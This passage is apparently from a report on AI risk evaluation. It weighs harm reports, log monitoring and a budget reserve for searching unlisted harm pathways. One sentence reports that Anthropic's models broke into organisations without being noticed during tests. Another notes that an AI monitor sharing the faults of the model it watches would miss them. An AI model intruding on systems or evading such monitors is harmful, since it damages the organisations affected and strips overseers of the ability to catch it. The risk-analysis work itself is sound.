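That comparison ignores differences in how harms unfold. Fraud consists of thousands of small thefts, so reports of the first hundred leave time to stop most of the rest. With C, many people might already be in hospital by the time of the first report. Reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data are still limited on how common and how serious AI-aided crime is in general.

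Some broad indicators sit between these extremes. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, for worrying behaviour by staff or models, and for training that departs from its published principles. Such a search could catch several routes to E before the damage is complete, without anyone specifying them in advance. The search would share a weakness with E itself if the AI that reads the logs had the same faults as the AI that wrote them.

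Late evidence can also correct an estimate that earlier tests supported. In the document accompanying Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### How much effort to keep for open-ended search

An analyst can also spend money looking for pathways that aren't on the list. Yu and colleagues call for sustained investment in this. They suggest having language models write new tests, putting many agents together to see what emerges, and setting up portals where outsiders can submit failures. They also want each benchmark to state which risks it leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed do so.

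The greedy rule can't directly rank a search for unlisted pathways, because nobody knows a pathway's marginal coverage before finding it, but a rough comparison is possible. Suppose a search costs as much as one indicator and finds pathways that carry 30% of the unlisted harm. If one new indicator that works 70% of the time can then cover those pathways, the expected gain is 21% of the unlisted harm for two units of budget, or 10.5% per unit.

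| Completeness of the list | Unlisted harm a year | Gain per unit of budget | When to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $2.1bn | $0.23bn | After backing up biological help and autonomous operation |
| 50% | $5bn | $0.53bn | After the first three indicators, before any backup |
| 20% | $20bn | $2.1bn | Before building any indicator |

The weakest assumption is that a search would find 30% of the unlisted harm. If it found only 3%, searching would rank below both of those backups, even for a list that was 20% complete. Nobody has a good estimate of this figure for AI, and the only way to get one is to run searches and record the results.

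That is a reason to reserve a fixed part of the budget for search, perhaps a fifth, instead of choosing between search and indicators for every dollar. Without a reserve, managers would tend to cut search merely because it may produce nothing for a year, while a benchmark produces a score every month. The analyst can then adjust the reserve according to results. If several searches by people with different backgrounds find only small variants of A and B, some of the money can go to backups. If one of them finds a pathway as large as C, the reserve was too small, and the analyst should run the greedy rule again with the new pathway on the list.
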